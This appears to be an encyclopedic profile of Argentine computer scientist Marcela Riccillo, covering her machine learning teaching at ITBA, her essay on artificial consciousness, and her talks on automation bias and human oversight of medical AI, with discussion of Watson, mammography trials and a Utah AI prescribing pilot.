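# Marcela Riccillo: Argentine computer scientist and public commentator on AI and robotics

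## Training, university teaching and work in AI

Marcela Riccillo is an Argentine computer scientist who teaches machine learning in Buenos Aires and explains robots and artificial intelligence (AI) to general audiences in Spanish. Riccillo holds a doctorate in computer science from the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) and has worked on AI at a hospital and at IBM. Since at least 2022, Riccillo has taught at the Instituto Tecnológico de Buenos Aires (ITBA), a private university known mainly for engineering.

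Machine learning, the subject Riccillo teaches most, means building a system by giving it examples from which it finds patterns, instead of writing every rule by hand. A program trained on vibration recordings from working and faulty motors can detect a fault in a new motor. Data science is the wider field of using statistics and computing to draw conclusions from large data sets. Its tools include machine learning, databases and charts. Humanoid robotics, which also appears in descriptions of Riccillo's work, deals with robots that have a roughly human body so that they can work in spaces and with tools made for people. Riccillo gives the example of stairs, which a robot on wheels cannot climb. It may be easier to give the robot legs than to change the building.

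### The doctorate

Riccillo's UBA doctorate is the only detail that appears in every profile. It is in the author note to *¿Robots con Conciencia Artificial?*, Riccillo's essay on artificial consciousness in the magazine of the informatics faculty at the National University of La Plata. The Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación mentioned it when reporting on a conference talk, and ITBA includes it in its course programmes. None of them gives the thesis's title, year or supervisor, so they don't establish what Riccillo researched, and the later career is not enough to infer that it was robotics. The profiles also omit Riccillo's first degree.

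Riccillo does seem to hold the doctorate. All these notices may rely on Riccillo's own account, but ITBA has Riccillo teach on an accredited master's programme and so has good reason to check. Riccillo already had the title when the essay and the newspaper report were published, so the doctorate came before the posts described next, or at least before the date at which each source records them.

The only other training on record is in languages. ITBA's *Certificación Avanzada en Data Science* (2026), the programme for an advanced data science certificate, lists English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German and Latin as languages Riccillo has studied.

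### UBA, the Hospital Italiano and IBM

According to an undated author note, Riccillo was both a professor of data science at UBA and an AI researcher at the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, a large private hospital. According to an undated report in La Nación, Riccillo worked at IBM on Watson, a system doctors could use to help make diagnoses.

It is unclear which came first. The newspaper report mentions the Moral Machine, an online survey about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the survey online in 2016, so the talk took place that year or later. The essay is harder to date. Riccillo wrote there that self-driving cars were not yet on sale but had covered many kilometres on the roads of several countries, which would fit much of the 2010s. The posts may also have overlapped. According to the author note, Riccillo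 held two jobs at once, and a third alongside them, or a move from one to another within a few months, would not be unusual for someone who teaches part-time.

There is even less information about what Riccillo did in these posts. Her subject at UBA is given as data science, but the faculty, course and dates are not. Her field at the hospital is given, but not her project, the data she worked with, or whether the work produced any software that was used on a ward. The essay mentions systems that suggest treatments to doctors after analysing large amounts of information, but only as a general example of what AI can do, and it doesn't indicate that Riccillo had built one. The newspaper named the IBM product but not her role. Someone who "works with Watson" might write its software, adapt it for a customer, train the customer's staff or present it to the public.

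The evidence for the posts at UBA and the hospital is a short note of the kind that authors usually supply themselves. A journalist reported the IBM job, most likely after hearing about it from Riccillo or the conference organisers. There is no particular reason to doubt either account, but none of the employers has confirmed the posts in these sources. ITBA's 2026 profile doesn't mention the hospital or IBM, and mentions UBA only for the doctorate. It is unknown when Riccillo left these posts, or whether Riccillo has left all of them.

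### Teaching at ITBA

Riccillo's teaching at ITBA is better documented, because the university itself published dated records of it. Her main course, *Técnicas y Algoritmos de Aprendizaje Automático* (techniques and algorithms of machine learning), is part of both the university's two-semester specialisation in data science and its longer master's degree.

Riccillo began teaching the course by mid-2022, possibly years earlier. CONEAU, the national agency that accredits Argentine degrees, approved the specialisation in July 2015, and ITBA's *Especialización en Ciencia de Datos* (2016) already included the course. That brochure lists no teachers for any course, only the director, the database researcher Alejandro Vaisman, so it does not show whether Riccillo taught it then. By July 2022, ITBA's *Maestría y Especialización en Ciencia de Datos* (2022) listed "Dra. Marcela Riccillo" as the teacher,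 as does ITBA's *Maestría y Especialización en Ciencia de Datos* (2025), from November of that year.

The students have degrees of at least four years, and not all of them are programmers. ITBA wants people from other professions on the programme and can require them to take a preparatory course in statistics, algorithms and databases. Each subject ends with at least a project and a final exam, and the pass mark is six out of ten. Riccillo's course complements a separate one on data mining, taught by someone else. Its stated aim is to teach students to devise tests that show which model suits a given problem.

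The syllabus opens with an older, logical picture of learning, based on the set of all rules that agree with the examples so far. This set is called the version space, and each new example removes the rules that contradict it. In any realistic problem the set is far too large to go through one by one, so learning becomes a heuristic search, which relies on rules of thumb. The next topic is bias, which here means the assumptions that lead an algorithm to prefer some rules over others, not prejudice. An algorithm with no bias could not generalise, because if every conceivable rule is allowed, the surviving rules split evenly between "yes" and "no" on any case outside the examples.

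Decision trees are the working example of this. A tree is a series of tests on the data, such as whether a customer has paid late before, and at each branch the algorithm picks the test that best separates the groups. A tree that grows until it fits every example will also fit chance patterns in those examples. Pruning removes the branches that do not help with new data. The pruned tree can be written as if-then rules, which are also on the syllabus.

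Bayesian learning replaces the striking out of rules with probabilities. A hypothesis *h* starts with some probability, and after the data *D* arrive its new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by how likely the data would be if *h* were true:

P(*h* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *h*) · P(*h*)

A poor hypothesis then loses weight gradually, and a single mistaken measurement no longer eliminates a good one.

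All of this assumes examples with known answers. Riccillo's course also takes in clustering, where the algorithm has to find groups without them. Agglomerative methods begin with every item as its own group and keep merging the two closest. The k-means method works the other way round, from a number of groups *k* that the user fixes in advance. It places *k* centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers (or at worst leaves unchanged) the total squared distance between the items and their centres,

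Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

where Cⱼ is the *j*-th group and μⱼ its centre. The result depends on where the centres started, so in practice people run the method several times and keep the best outcome.

The rest of the list covers support vector machines and neural networks. Support vector machines separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. In neural networks, layers of simple units pass weighted sums to one another, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. There is also an introduction to deep learning, which uses many such layers.

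ITBA printed the same list of classical methods for the course in 2022 and 2025, although large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came into wide use in between. The brochure is weak evidence of what happens in class, since it lists only "minimum contents" and Riccillo can teach beyond them.

ITBA also runs shorter certificates, and in 2026 it listed Riccillo on three. The largest is the advanced certificate in data science, a 119-hour online course with classes two evenings a week. She teaches it with Vaisman, Leticia Gómez and Ariel Aizemberg. ITBA does not say who teaches which module, but Riccillo probably teaches the one on AI and machine learning, because the other modules match her colleagues' specialities in databases, geographic information and visualisation. That module covers classification, clustering, decision trees and neural networks, with case studies in prediction.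 Applicants for the certificate must first pass an exam on databases and SQL, the standard language for querying them.

Riccillo is the only teacher listed on the two other certificates, and they probably come closest to Riccillo's own idea of how to introduce the subject. ITBA's *Certificación Profesional en Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) is an in-person workshop for professionals, students, managers and anyone curious about the subject. It requires no programming experience. Participants learn R, a language made for statistics, as they go, and pass by completing three assignments, alone or in pairs. The workshop covers largely the same methods as the master's course, with more attention to measuring a model's performance, and then applies them to images and text. In one exercise, participants use k-means, a simple method, to divide a picture into regions by the colours of its pixels, without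 telling the program what the picture contains.

ITBA's *Certificación Profesional en Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada* (2026) takes 36 hours, 27 of them in the classroom. It has a module each on sound, images and text, followed by one on building simple interfaces with buttons and forms in Python. The suggested applications are counting stock in a warehouse, spotting anomalies in an X-ray, recognising a caller's emotion on a support line and sorting thousands of survey answers by topic. According to the course introduction, the participant's job is to be "the architect of the solution" rather than an expert programmer, which means identifying the problem, training the model and automating the work. The introduction also presents AI as a way to create tools that assist people, not as a replacement for them. The text is unsigned, so this is primarily ITBA's position, though Riccillo has argued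 much the same elsewhere.

None of the three certificates covers large language models either. In the two that Riccillo teaches alone, participants work with text by preparing a collection of documents and then grouping or classifying them, which they can do on a personal computer and follow at every step. That is a reasonable choice for beginners, but it leaves out the kind of AI that most of them will have used before they enrol.

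### Work in industry and publications

According to the nearly identical biographies on all three 2026 certificates, Riccillo has more than fifteen years of experience in companies and institutions, working on information technology projects and AI applied to industry. If the figure was current, this work began around 2011 or earlier. Biographies of this kind get copied from year to year, so it may well have begun earlier still. The period presumably includes IBM and the Hospital Italiano, but ITBA names no employer, client, project or sector, and the wording doesn't show whether Riccillo was on the staff or a consultant. At present, no particular AI system can be identified as Riccillo's work.

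Riccillo's publications are similarly hard to identify. The biography mentions conference papers and articles in popular science magazines, but it gives no titles and names only one magazine, *Muy Interesante*. Anyone can find and read the La Plata essay, but it is a two-page popular piece without data, experiments or references. For now, only job titles support Riccillo's standing as a researcher, whereas dated programmes from the university that offers the courses document the teaching.

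## Explaining robots, learning and artificial consciousness

The La Plata essay, *¿Robots con Conciencia Artificial?*, appeared in June 2016 in the third issue of the informatics faculty's magazine, Bit & Byte, and the dean, Armando De Giusti, mentioned it in the editorial. The author note lists Riccillo's posts at UBA and the Hospital Italiano, so she held them around the middle of 2016.

### From robot arms to humanoids

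Riccillo begins by stating that today's robots have no consciousness, emotions or feelings, then explains what a robot is through its history. People first imagined robots with a face, arms and legs, but later found other shapes more useful. They replaced horses with cars and used robot arms to build the cars. University research on these arms improved prostheses and eventually produced mobile robots, which moved on wheels or insect-like legs. A mobile robot cannot trail a power cable, so it needs batteries, as well as an onboard microprocessor to carry what Riccillo calls "the intelligence".

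The quotation marks are Riccillo's, and the word means something modest here. A robot has artificial intelligence if it can interact with its surroundings and act accordingly. A sensor detects a wall, and an instruction that a person wrote beforehand makes the robot turn. Riccillo had drawn the line in the same place a few years earlier, in an interview for Conectar Igualdad's *Robótica*, a magazine issue from the state programme that gave netbooks to Argentine students. A crane that moves only as its operator directs has no intelligence, Riccillo said there, but a robot that avoids the table or learns where things are does. (The issue carries no date. Its masthead and a remark about the previous year's robot football championship put it in 2012 or 2013.)

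Humanoid robots returned with Asimo, which Honda introduced in 2000. Riccillo said in the interview that until then, people expected robotics to help disabled people mainly through better prostheses. After Asimo, the idea was that the robot itself would help, by fetching things or reminding someone to take medicine. The essay calls this service robotics. Japanese researchers had Japan's many very old people in mind.

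Riccillo says the human shape suits spaces that people built for themselves, such as those with stairs, and makes interaction easier. She also says that robots are meant for the "three Ds", work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. That is a reason to build robots, but stairs are a better argument for making them humanoid, because robot arms and vacuum cleaners do dull and dirty work without looking human. The humanoids in the essay are waiters in China, receptionists with realistic artificial skin in Japan and a robot actor that greets museum visitors in England. Waiting tables may be dull, but none of these jobs is especially dirty or dangerous, and a receptionist's human face is there for its effect on visitors.

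### Learning from examples

In a talk at a conference in Buenos Aires, Riccillo explained how machines learn. Instead of programming a machine with a definition of a desk, she said, she gives it examples of desks, and it can then recognise a new one. La Nación covered the talk in *El desafío ético de la inteligencia artificial*.

The advantage is clear to anyone who tries to write the rule by hand. A flat top on four legs also describes a dining table, and some desks have no legs at all. With a neural network, the programmer skips the definition and sets up a search:

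θ* = argmin Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its correct label, f_θ the network with its adjustable weights θ, and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the total penalty small. Riccillo's short version leaves out that the examples must include pictures of other objects. Without them, a network that answered "desk" to everything would get a perfect score.

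To show how this goes wrong, Riccillo cited Google image software that treated a person's arm as part of a dumbbell. The error appeared in a research test, although the newspaper's summary makes it sound like a fault in image search. Google Research's *Inceptionism* explains that the company's researchers had a network produce images of what it had learned, to check whether it had learned the right features. The method is roughly to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network gives a high score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Google Research suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without one.

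Suppose that all thousand dumbbell photos in a training set show someone lifting the weight. The rules "a metal weight" and "a metal weight with an arm" then give the same answer on every picture and receive the same penalty, so both remain in what Riccillo's ITBA course calls the version space. Even a million more photos of people lifting dumbbells would not separate the two rules, but one photo of a dumbbell lying on the floor would, because they give different answers for it.

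Riccillo later drew the practical lesson in a comment for El Cronista's *No es ciencia ficción*, an undated article published after the Covid-19 pandemic began. She said that the data should be representative of the problem, and that developers should ask clients or specialists what the system needs to do and then test it in different situations.

This is in tension with the essay, where Riccillo writes that humanoids follow their programming "absolutely" and that everything they do rests on programming by humans. That is true of the robot that turns at a wall. In the dumbbell case, people wrote the training procedure and chose the photos, but nobody wrote a rule that included an arm, and the researchers needed a special technique to discover that the system had learned to include one. Riccillo's claim holds in the sense that people supply everything the system learns from and can be held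 responsible for it, but not in the sense that someone decided on each behaviour or could have predicted it.

She later said that the machine learns what the human teaches it. This is closer but still not right, since nobody meant to teach the network about arms. In the same El Cronista article, Adrián Lasso, a vice-president of the Argentine software company Baufest, points out that these algorithms find patterns of behaviour that people had not noticed.

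The essay aged better as a description of robots in particular. Ten years later, Parada (2026) still wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots are pre-programmed or remotely operated for narrow, repetitive tasks. Parada was announcing a Google DeepMind product meant to change this, so had a reason to stress the contrast.

### Common sense and the robots of 2026

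Near the end of the essay, Riccillo writes that robots "could hardly attain" common sense. AI researchers usually use that term for everyday knowledge, such as that a dropped cup may break or that a dumbbell does not come with an arm. Her explanation is instead that people bring their feelings, experiences and emotions to every decision.

If common sense means everyday knowledge, the claim looks much weaker than it did in 2016. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new machine within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The company's own figures showed that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks. One of the models is for what Google calls embodied reasoning. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER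 2*, explain that a robot in an everyday setting needs an accurate sense of space and must also time its decisions to what is happening around it.

With these models, a humanoid can walk across a room and tidy up, which takes some everyday knowledge of what objects are and how to handle them. Clumsiness is a separate problem, since a person with stiff fingers can still have common sense. The phrase "hardly attain" now looks too pessimistic for this kind of common sense, although a robot that succeeds in a demonstration may still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

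If common sense means deciding with feelings, none of these results matters, because a robot could tidy a room perfectly and feel nothing. But Riccillo would then mostly be repeating the essay's first sentence, that robots have no feelings, and would still need to argue that feelings improve decisions. That claim has some merit, since someone who has been seriously ill may judge a treatment's side effects better than someone who has only read about them. But feelings also lead people into bad decisions, which the essay does not discuss.

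### Projected feelings

Riccillo says people think robots have feelings because they project their own onto them. A robot with striking eyes or walking legs is still a machine, and it has no desires or intentions. In the Conectar Igualdad interview, she said that robots express feelings but do not have them. A robot cannot refuse to do something because it doesn't feel like it.

In the same interview, Riccillo recounted what researchers had told her about a robot that received guests at a hotel in Spain. Adults were rather afraid of it, while children went up and touched it. The robot was the same for both, so the difference came from the people. She also contrasted a Western view of robots as tools, always accompanied by some fear for jobs, with an Eastern view of them as companions, inspired by the comic-book robot Astro Boy. That contrast is a very broad generalisation, but it also explains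 reactions to robots by differences between people.

People can also project human qualities onto programs that have no body. BBVA OpenMind discusses this in connection with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the 1960s to play a psychiatrist in typed conversation. Google's LaMDA, a much more capable chatbot, generated the claim that it was "in fact, a person" in a conversation with the engineer Blake Lemoine, according to Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient*. Lemoine had worked on LaMDA for months and came to believe it was sentient even though he knew it was software.

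In Perfil's *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026), an interview from a visit to Buenos Aires, the German philosopher says that our empathy with robots is an illusion, not a deception. As these words are ordinarily used, a deception ends when the person learns the truth, while an optical illusion continues even for someone who knows how it works. Most people who feel sorry for a robot know that it is a machine. Lemoine's case is different because he drew a conclusion from the impression.

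People would project feelings onto robots whether or not the robots had any, so the impression that a robot feels something is poor evidence that it does. But this projection is not evidence that the robot feels nothing. To argue that robots feel nothing, Riccillo relies on the argument from programming, which is weaker for systems that learn.

### Complete AI and artificial consciousness

The essay is least clear on artificial consciousness, the hypothetical capacity of a machine to have experiences or be aware of itself. Riccillo writes that it is "also called" complete artificial intelligence or superintelligence. In the talk, according to La Nación, she instead described complete AI as something so complex that it might give rise to a kind of artificial consciousness, and the device could then think in terms of its own interests. These accounts are inconsistent, because the essay treats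 complete AI and artificial consciousness as the same thing, while the talk treats complete AI as a possible cause of artificial consciousness.

Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. This ability can be tested by setting tasks, but it is distinct from experience, which Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, illustrates with the question of what a person feels on seeing the colour red. A camera with simple software can sort red tomatoes from green ones, but hardly anyone supposes that it has such a feeling. A mouse very probably feels pain, though it would be very bad at most office work.

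Asking a system whether it is conscious does not settle the question either. Telos describes a dispute about what people experience when they look at *Las Meninas*, Velázquez's crowded painting of the Spanish court. Some researchers identify conscious experience with what viewers can report afterwards, while others think viewers experience nearly the whole painting but can report only part of it. Chatbots, by contrast, learn from text by people who have experiences, so they can produce fluent reports of experience without necessarily having any.

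A machine's abilities might still be connected to whether it has experiences. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, a capable enough machine with the right organisation would be conscious, but if it depends on being a living organism, no amount of ability would be enough. Riccillo does not choose between these views, and notes in the essay that nobody knows for certain how biological consciousness works.

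The talk probably gives the best reading of Riccillo's view, in which complete AI is a level of ability far beyond today's, consciousness might come with it, and neither exists yet. "Also called" would then be loose wording in a two-page popular article. This reading also fits the earlier interview, where she was "totally against" conscious robots because they would suffer, for example when an owner replaced one with a newer model. That objection is about experience, so it would apply equally to a conscious robot of very limited ability. It also assumes that a machine's suffering would matter morally.

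Her comment in El Cronista is harder to reconcile with her other statements. She said that there is no general AI and no sign that there will be, and that machines therefore have no consciousness, intention or feelings. This follows only if nothing can be conscious without general intelligence, and the mouse is a good reason to doubt that. In the talk she had said only that complete AI might lead to consciousness, not that consciousness required it. She still seems to treat the two as the same thing, as in the essay.

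Riccillo also appears to have become more sceptical as the technology improved. In the interview she thought conscious robots were possible, because researchers usually reach the goals they set themselves. In 2016 she wrote that nobody knew whether artificial consciousness would ever exist. Her later remark was about general AI, which is a slightly different subject, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But her claim of "no sign" is difficult to defend now that chatbots hold fluent conversations and a single family of models can control a humanoid's whole body.

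## Talks and media commentary on medicine, ethics and trust in AI

Riccillo's fullest public statement on medicine is her Buenos Aires talk "How artificial intelligence and robotics help in medicine" (title translated), in which she also used the example of the desks. She gave it at the first Congreso Argentino de Ciencias de la Informática y Desarrollos de Investigación (CACIDI), a computer science congress at UBA's Faculty of Economic Sciences. La Nación's report is undated, but the congress ran from 30 November to 2 December 2016, according to the volume of its papers, IEEE's *Congreso Argentino de Ciencias de la Informatica y Desarrollos de Investigacion* (2016). Riccillo was therefore at IBM by the end of 2016, about five months after the La Plata magazine listed her at UBA and the Hospital Italiano.

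The volume doesn't include Riccillo's talk, so the newspaper is the only source for what she said. It does include a paper on using a neural network to classify microcalcifications on mammograms. These tiny deposits can be an early sign of breast cancer. Reading mammograms has since become one of the best-tested uses of AI in medicine, and some of the evidence discussed below on Riccillo's argument comes from it.

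### Watson and the Da Vinci robot

One of the two systems Riccillo discussed was Watson, IBM's question-answering program, which had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM offered it to hospitals as clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or suggestions on diagnosis or treatment. Riccillo described this kind of AI as an assistant that goes through a great deal of information and has it at hand when someone needs it.

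The information came from a large database of current medical research and from the patient's own record. KevinMD's *IBM's Watson starts medical career* (2013), a post on a physicians' blog, described Watson as essentially a "gigantic contextual search engine" with elaborate algorithms on top. The blogger expected it to rearrange a patient's record around the doctor's current question and to point out discrepancies, gaps and repetitions.

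For a question with several possible answers, Watson produced a ranked list. The quiz version generated many candidate answers, looked for evidence on each and gave that evidence a set of scores s₁ to sₙ. It then combined the scores into a single confidence figure, roughly like this:

P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ))

The weights w came from training on old questions with known answers, so a confidence of 90% meant that about nine in ten answers with similar scores had been right on those questions. The figure can be badly wrong for a patient unlike the cases used in training, and the screen may not show that.

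Watson did poorly in medicine. In November 2016, the month the congress opened, auditors at the University of Texas System reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a Watson-based cancer adviser that its doctors were not using on patients. In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the health news outlet STAT that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from a related product, Watson for Oncology. Doctors had trained it largely on invented cases. In one test case, it recommended that a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding receive a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding. No real patient was involved, and an oncologist would probably have noticed the error. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

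The other system, Da Vinci, is a set of robotic arms for keyhole surgery. La Nación reported that two were in use in Argentina at the time of the talk, one at the Hospital Italiano and one at a hospital in Malvinas Argentinas, in Buenos Aires province. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the arms repeat the movements inside the patient on a smaller scale. At three to one, a hand movement of three centimetres becomes one centimetre at the instrument. The software also filters out hand tremor. *Cirurgia robótica e transformação paradigmática na medicina* (2026), a Brazilian conference paper, lists precision, reduced tremor and a magnified three-dimensional view as the gains over ordinary keyhole surgery.

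By Riccillo's definition, Da Vinci has hardly any artificial intelligence. Like the crane in her Conectar Igualdad interview, it moves only as its operator directs. In *Tendencias y tecnologías principales*, an article for an Argentine automation magazine, Buresti (2022) also described the "robot surgeons" of the time as remote manipulators more than autonomous robots. He thought, however, that better imaging and AI-based control were changing that quickly. Because the surgeon makes every decision with Da Vinci, Riccillo's warning about trust applies instead to systems like Watson, which give a person an answer to accept or reject.

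### Blind trust and the last word

When an audience member asked about the risks of AI, Riccillo warned that people may come to think something must be true because an AI system has stated it. For that reason, she said, a human should always have the last word. She saw blind trust in such systems as the real and nearest risk, and said people would have to learn to avoid it. She had also discussed machines that think in terms of their own interests, but considered them a problem that was still distant.

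Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is reason to doubt it. Psychologists had studied it in aircraft cockpits since the 1990s. It was still a sensible problem for Riccillo to raise in 2016, when an audience asking about the dangers of AI might have expected to hear about robots taking over.

Her reason for the rule is weaker than the rule itself. According to La Nación, she said the human should decide "because the machine is still programmed by a person". That explains why a machine can be wrong, since people make mistakes when they program it or choose the examples it learns from. But the doctor also makes mistakes, and is usually not the person who programmed the machine, so the fact that a person programmed it isn't by itself a reason to prefer the doctor's judgement.

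In the June essay, Riccillo again argued that machines may suggest but the human must decide, because people bring feelings and experience to decisions. In medicine, this argument is most convincing when the doctor knows something the software does not. A patient may have stopped taking a drug that is still on the record, or may care more about being able to work next month than about a small gain in life expectancy. A doctor who has just spoken to that patient has better reason to overrule the program than one who has only the same scan and record as the program.

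Riccillo also backed a course in AI ethics for every university degree that covers AI. She said this was already recommended, though the newspaper did not report by whom. The talk also touched on the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars in which participants might have to choose, for instance, between saving a passenger and saving several pedestrians. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million such decisions and found strong preferences for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

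The survey is a good classroom exercise because it makes students say which lives they would put first. But it only measures what people prefer, and a majority can prefer something unjust. It also raises a difficulty for Riccillo's rule, because a car about to crash has only a fraction of a second, too little time to consult anyone. People have to decide beforehand, when they design and approve the car, so "the last word" can only mean responsibility for the design.

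### What doctors do with wrong advice

Two experiments support Riccillo's worry. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, from 82% to about 45%.

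In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in chatbot advice affected doctors' diagnoses. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice for every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

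All of these doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to judge its output critically. Riccillo hopes people can learn not to trust blindly, but such training evidently doesn't eliminate blind trust, although it may reduce it. The experiment can't show by how much, because there was no untrained group. It also doesn't show that doctors do better without AI, since both groups had it. Half the cases in the second group contained an error, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from an AI product.

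### When a human check improves a decision

How much a reviewer adds depends on two rates. Suppose an AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a fraction *c* of its errors, but also wrongly overturns a fraction *w* of its correct answers. The accuracy after review is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

so the review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. Take an AI that is right 90 times in 100, and a doctor who corrects half of its errors and overturns one in twenty of its correct answers. The doctor gains 5 cases and loses 4.5, and accuracy rises to 90.5%. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, the same doctor lowers accuracy to about 94.6%. A doctor who approves everything changes nothing, and the check is then a formality.

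This treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a review that catches a few grave errors may be worth many needless corrections. Still, as the AI improves, the person checking it has to be more selective, and staying alert for errors gets harder as they become rarer.

The Swedish mammography trial is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography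 screening with standard double reading*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't produce more false alarms.

The percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the "interval" cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. That uncertainty matters because some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow ones that would never have caused harm. The trial does establish fairly firmly that the AI-supported method is no worse and takes much less work. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

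Riccillo would probably approve of this arrangement, in which the software assists and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. But the benefit came partly from doing fewer human checks on easy cases and saving the second reader for difficult ones. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, posed a harder case for the rule. In February 2020 he asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80%. If those are the only facts, choosing the human doubles the risk of failure. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, an article in a University of Chile magazine, calls the choice misleading. One of its graphs shows how the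 preference between human and robot varies with how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

To see why that matters, suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are typical and 100 are unusual. The AI would cure 855 of the typical patients and 45 of the unusual ones, or 90% overall. The human surgeon would cure 738 and 62, or 80%. An unusual patient should choose the human surgeon despite the worse average. Sending each group to the surgeon that does better with it would cure 917 patients, more than either surgeon alone. So a human decision can improve results even when the AI is better on average, as long as someone can tell which patients are unusual. If nobody can, the average is the best guide, and more patients will die if they insist on the human surgeon.

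The patient in Hinton's example also has a last word, in choosing the surgeon. Riccillo's rule doesn't specify which human should decide, or at what stage. The rule would allow a machine to operate if the patient had agreed and a hospital had tested the machine. Riccillo probably meant something closer to a much stricter rule, under which a doctor approves each step.

On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, so only this stage follows the strong form of Riccillo's rule. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and later checks only a weekly sample.

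A hundred patients is a small sample for detecting serious errors. If the AI makes a serious error with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. With *n* = 100, that chance is still 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the error rate could be nearly 3% even if the physician sees no serious errors. With 500 patients, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 0.6%. Both rates assume that the physician notices every serious error. They double if the physician notices only half, which seems quite possible given the experiments on automation bias.

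The pilot is still reasonable because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most mistakes with those should be mild and easy to reverse, though the same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy. The pilot would be more informative if physicians wrote down their own prescription for some patients before seeing the AI's. Agreement would then count as evidence, because a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may simply be going along with it.

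### Appearances up to 2026

Riccillo's known press appearances are few, and most date from 2016 or earlier. The Conectar Igualdad interview is from 2012 or 2013, the La Plata essay and the CACIDI talk are from 2016, and the comment in El Cronista is from some time after the pandemic began.

Her view of human judgement is nearly the same in the essay and the talk. Her later comment in El Cronista is consistent with that view, but its advice on data and testing is for developers. This puts part of the safeguard before anyone uses the system, which is more dependable, given the experiments on automation bias, than counting on a tired doctor to spot an error.

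ITBA's *Syllabus 2026 Data Science* (January 2026) describes Riccillo as a former robotics columnist on Radio Palermo, a Buenos Aires station. It also lists talks at TEDxRosario and TEDxBarcelona, which are locally organised events licensed by TED. It gives no dates or titles for the column or the talks, and no recording or transcript of the column has surfaced.

No known broadcast or print interview with Riccillo definitely dates from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Chatbots have made her 2016 warning much more relevant. Watson was a product for hospitals, where a trained doctor stood between the program and the patient. Anyone can now ask a chatbot a medical question at home and act on the answer, which leaves the final decision to patients, who usually lack the training to judge that answer. It is unknown whether Riccillo has commented publicly on this. On this evidence, she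 is an occasional commentator who once had a regular radio column.
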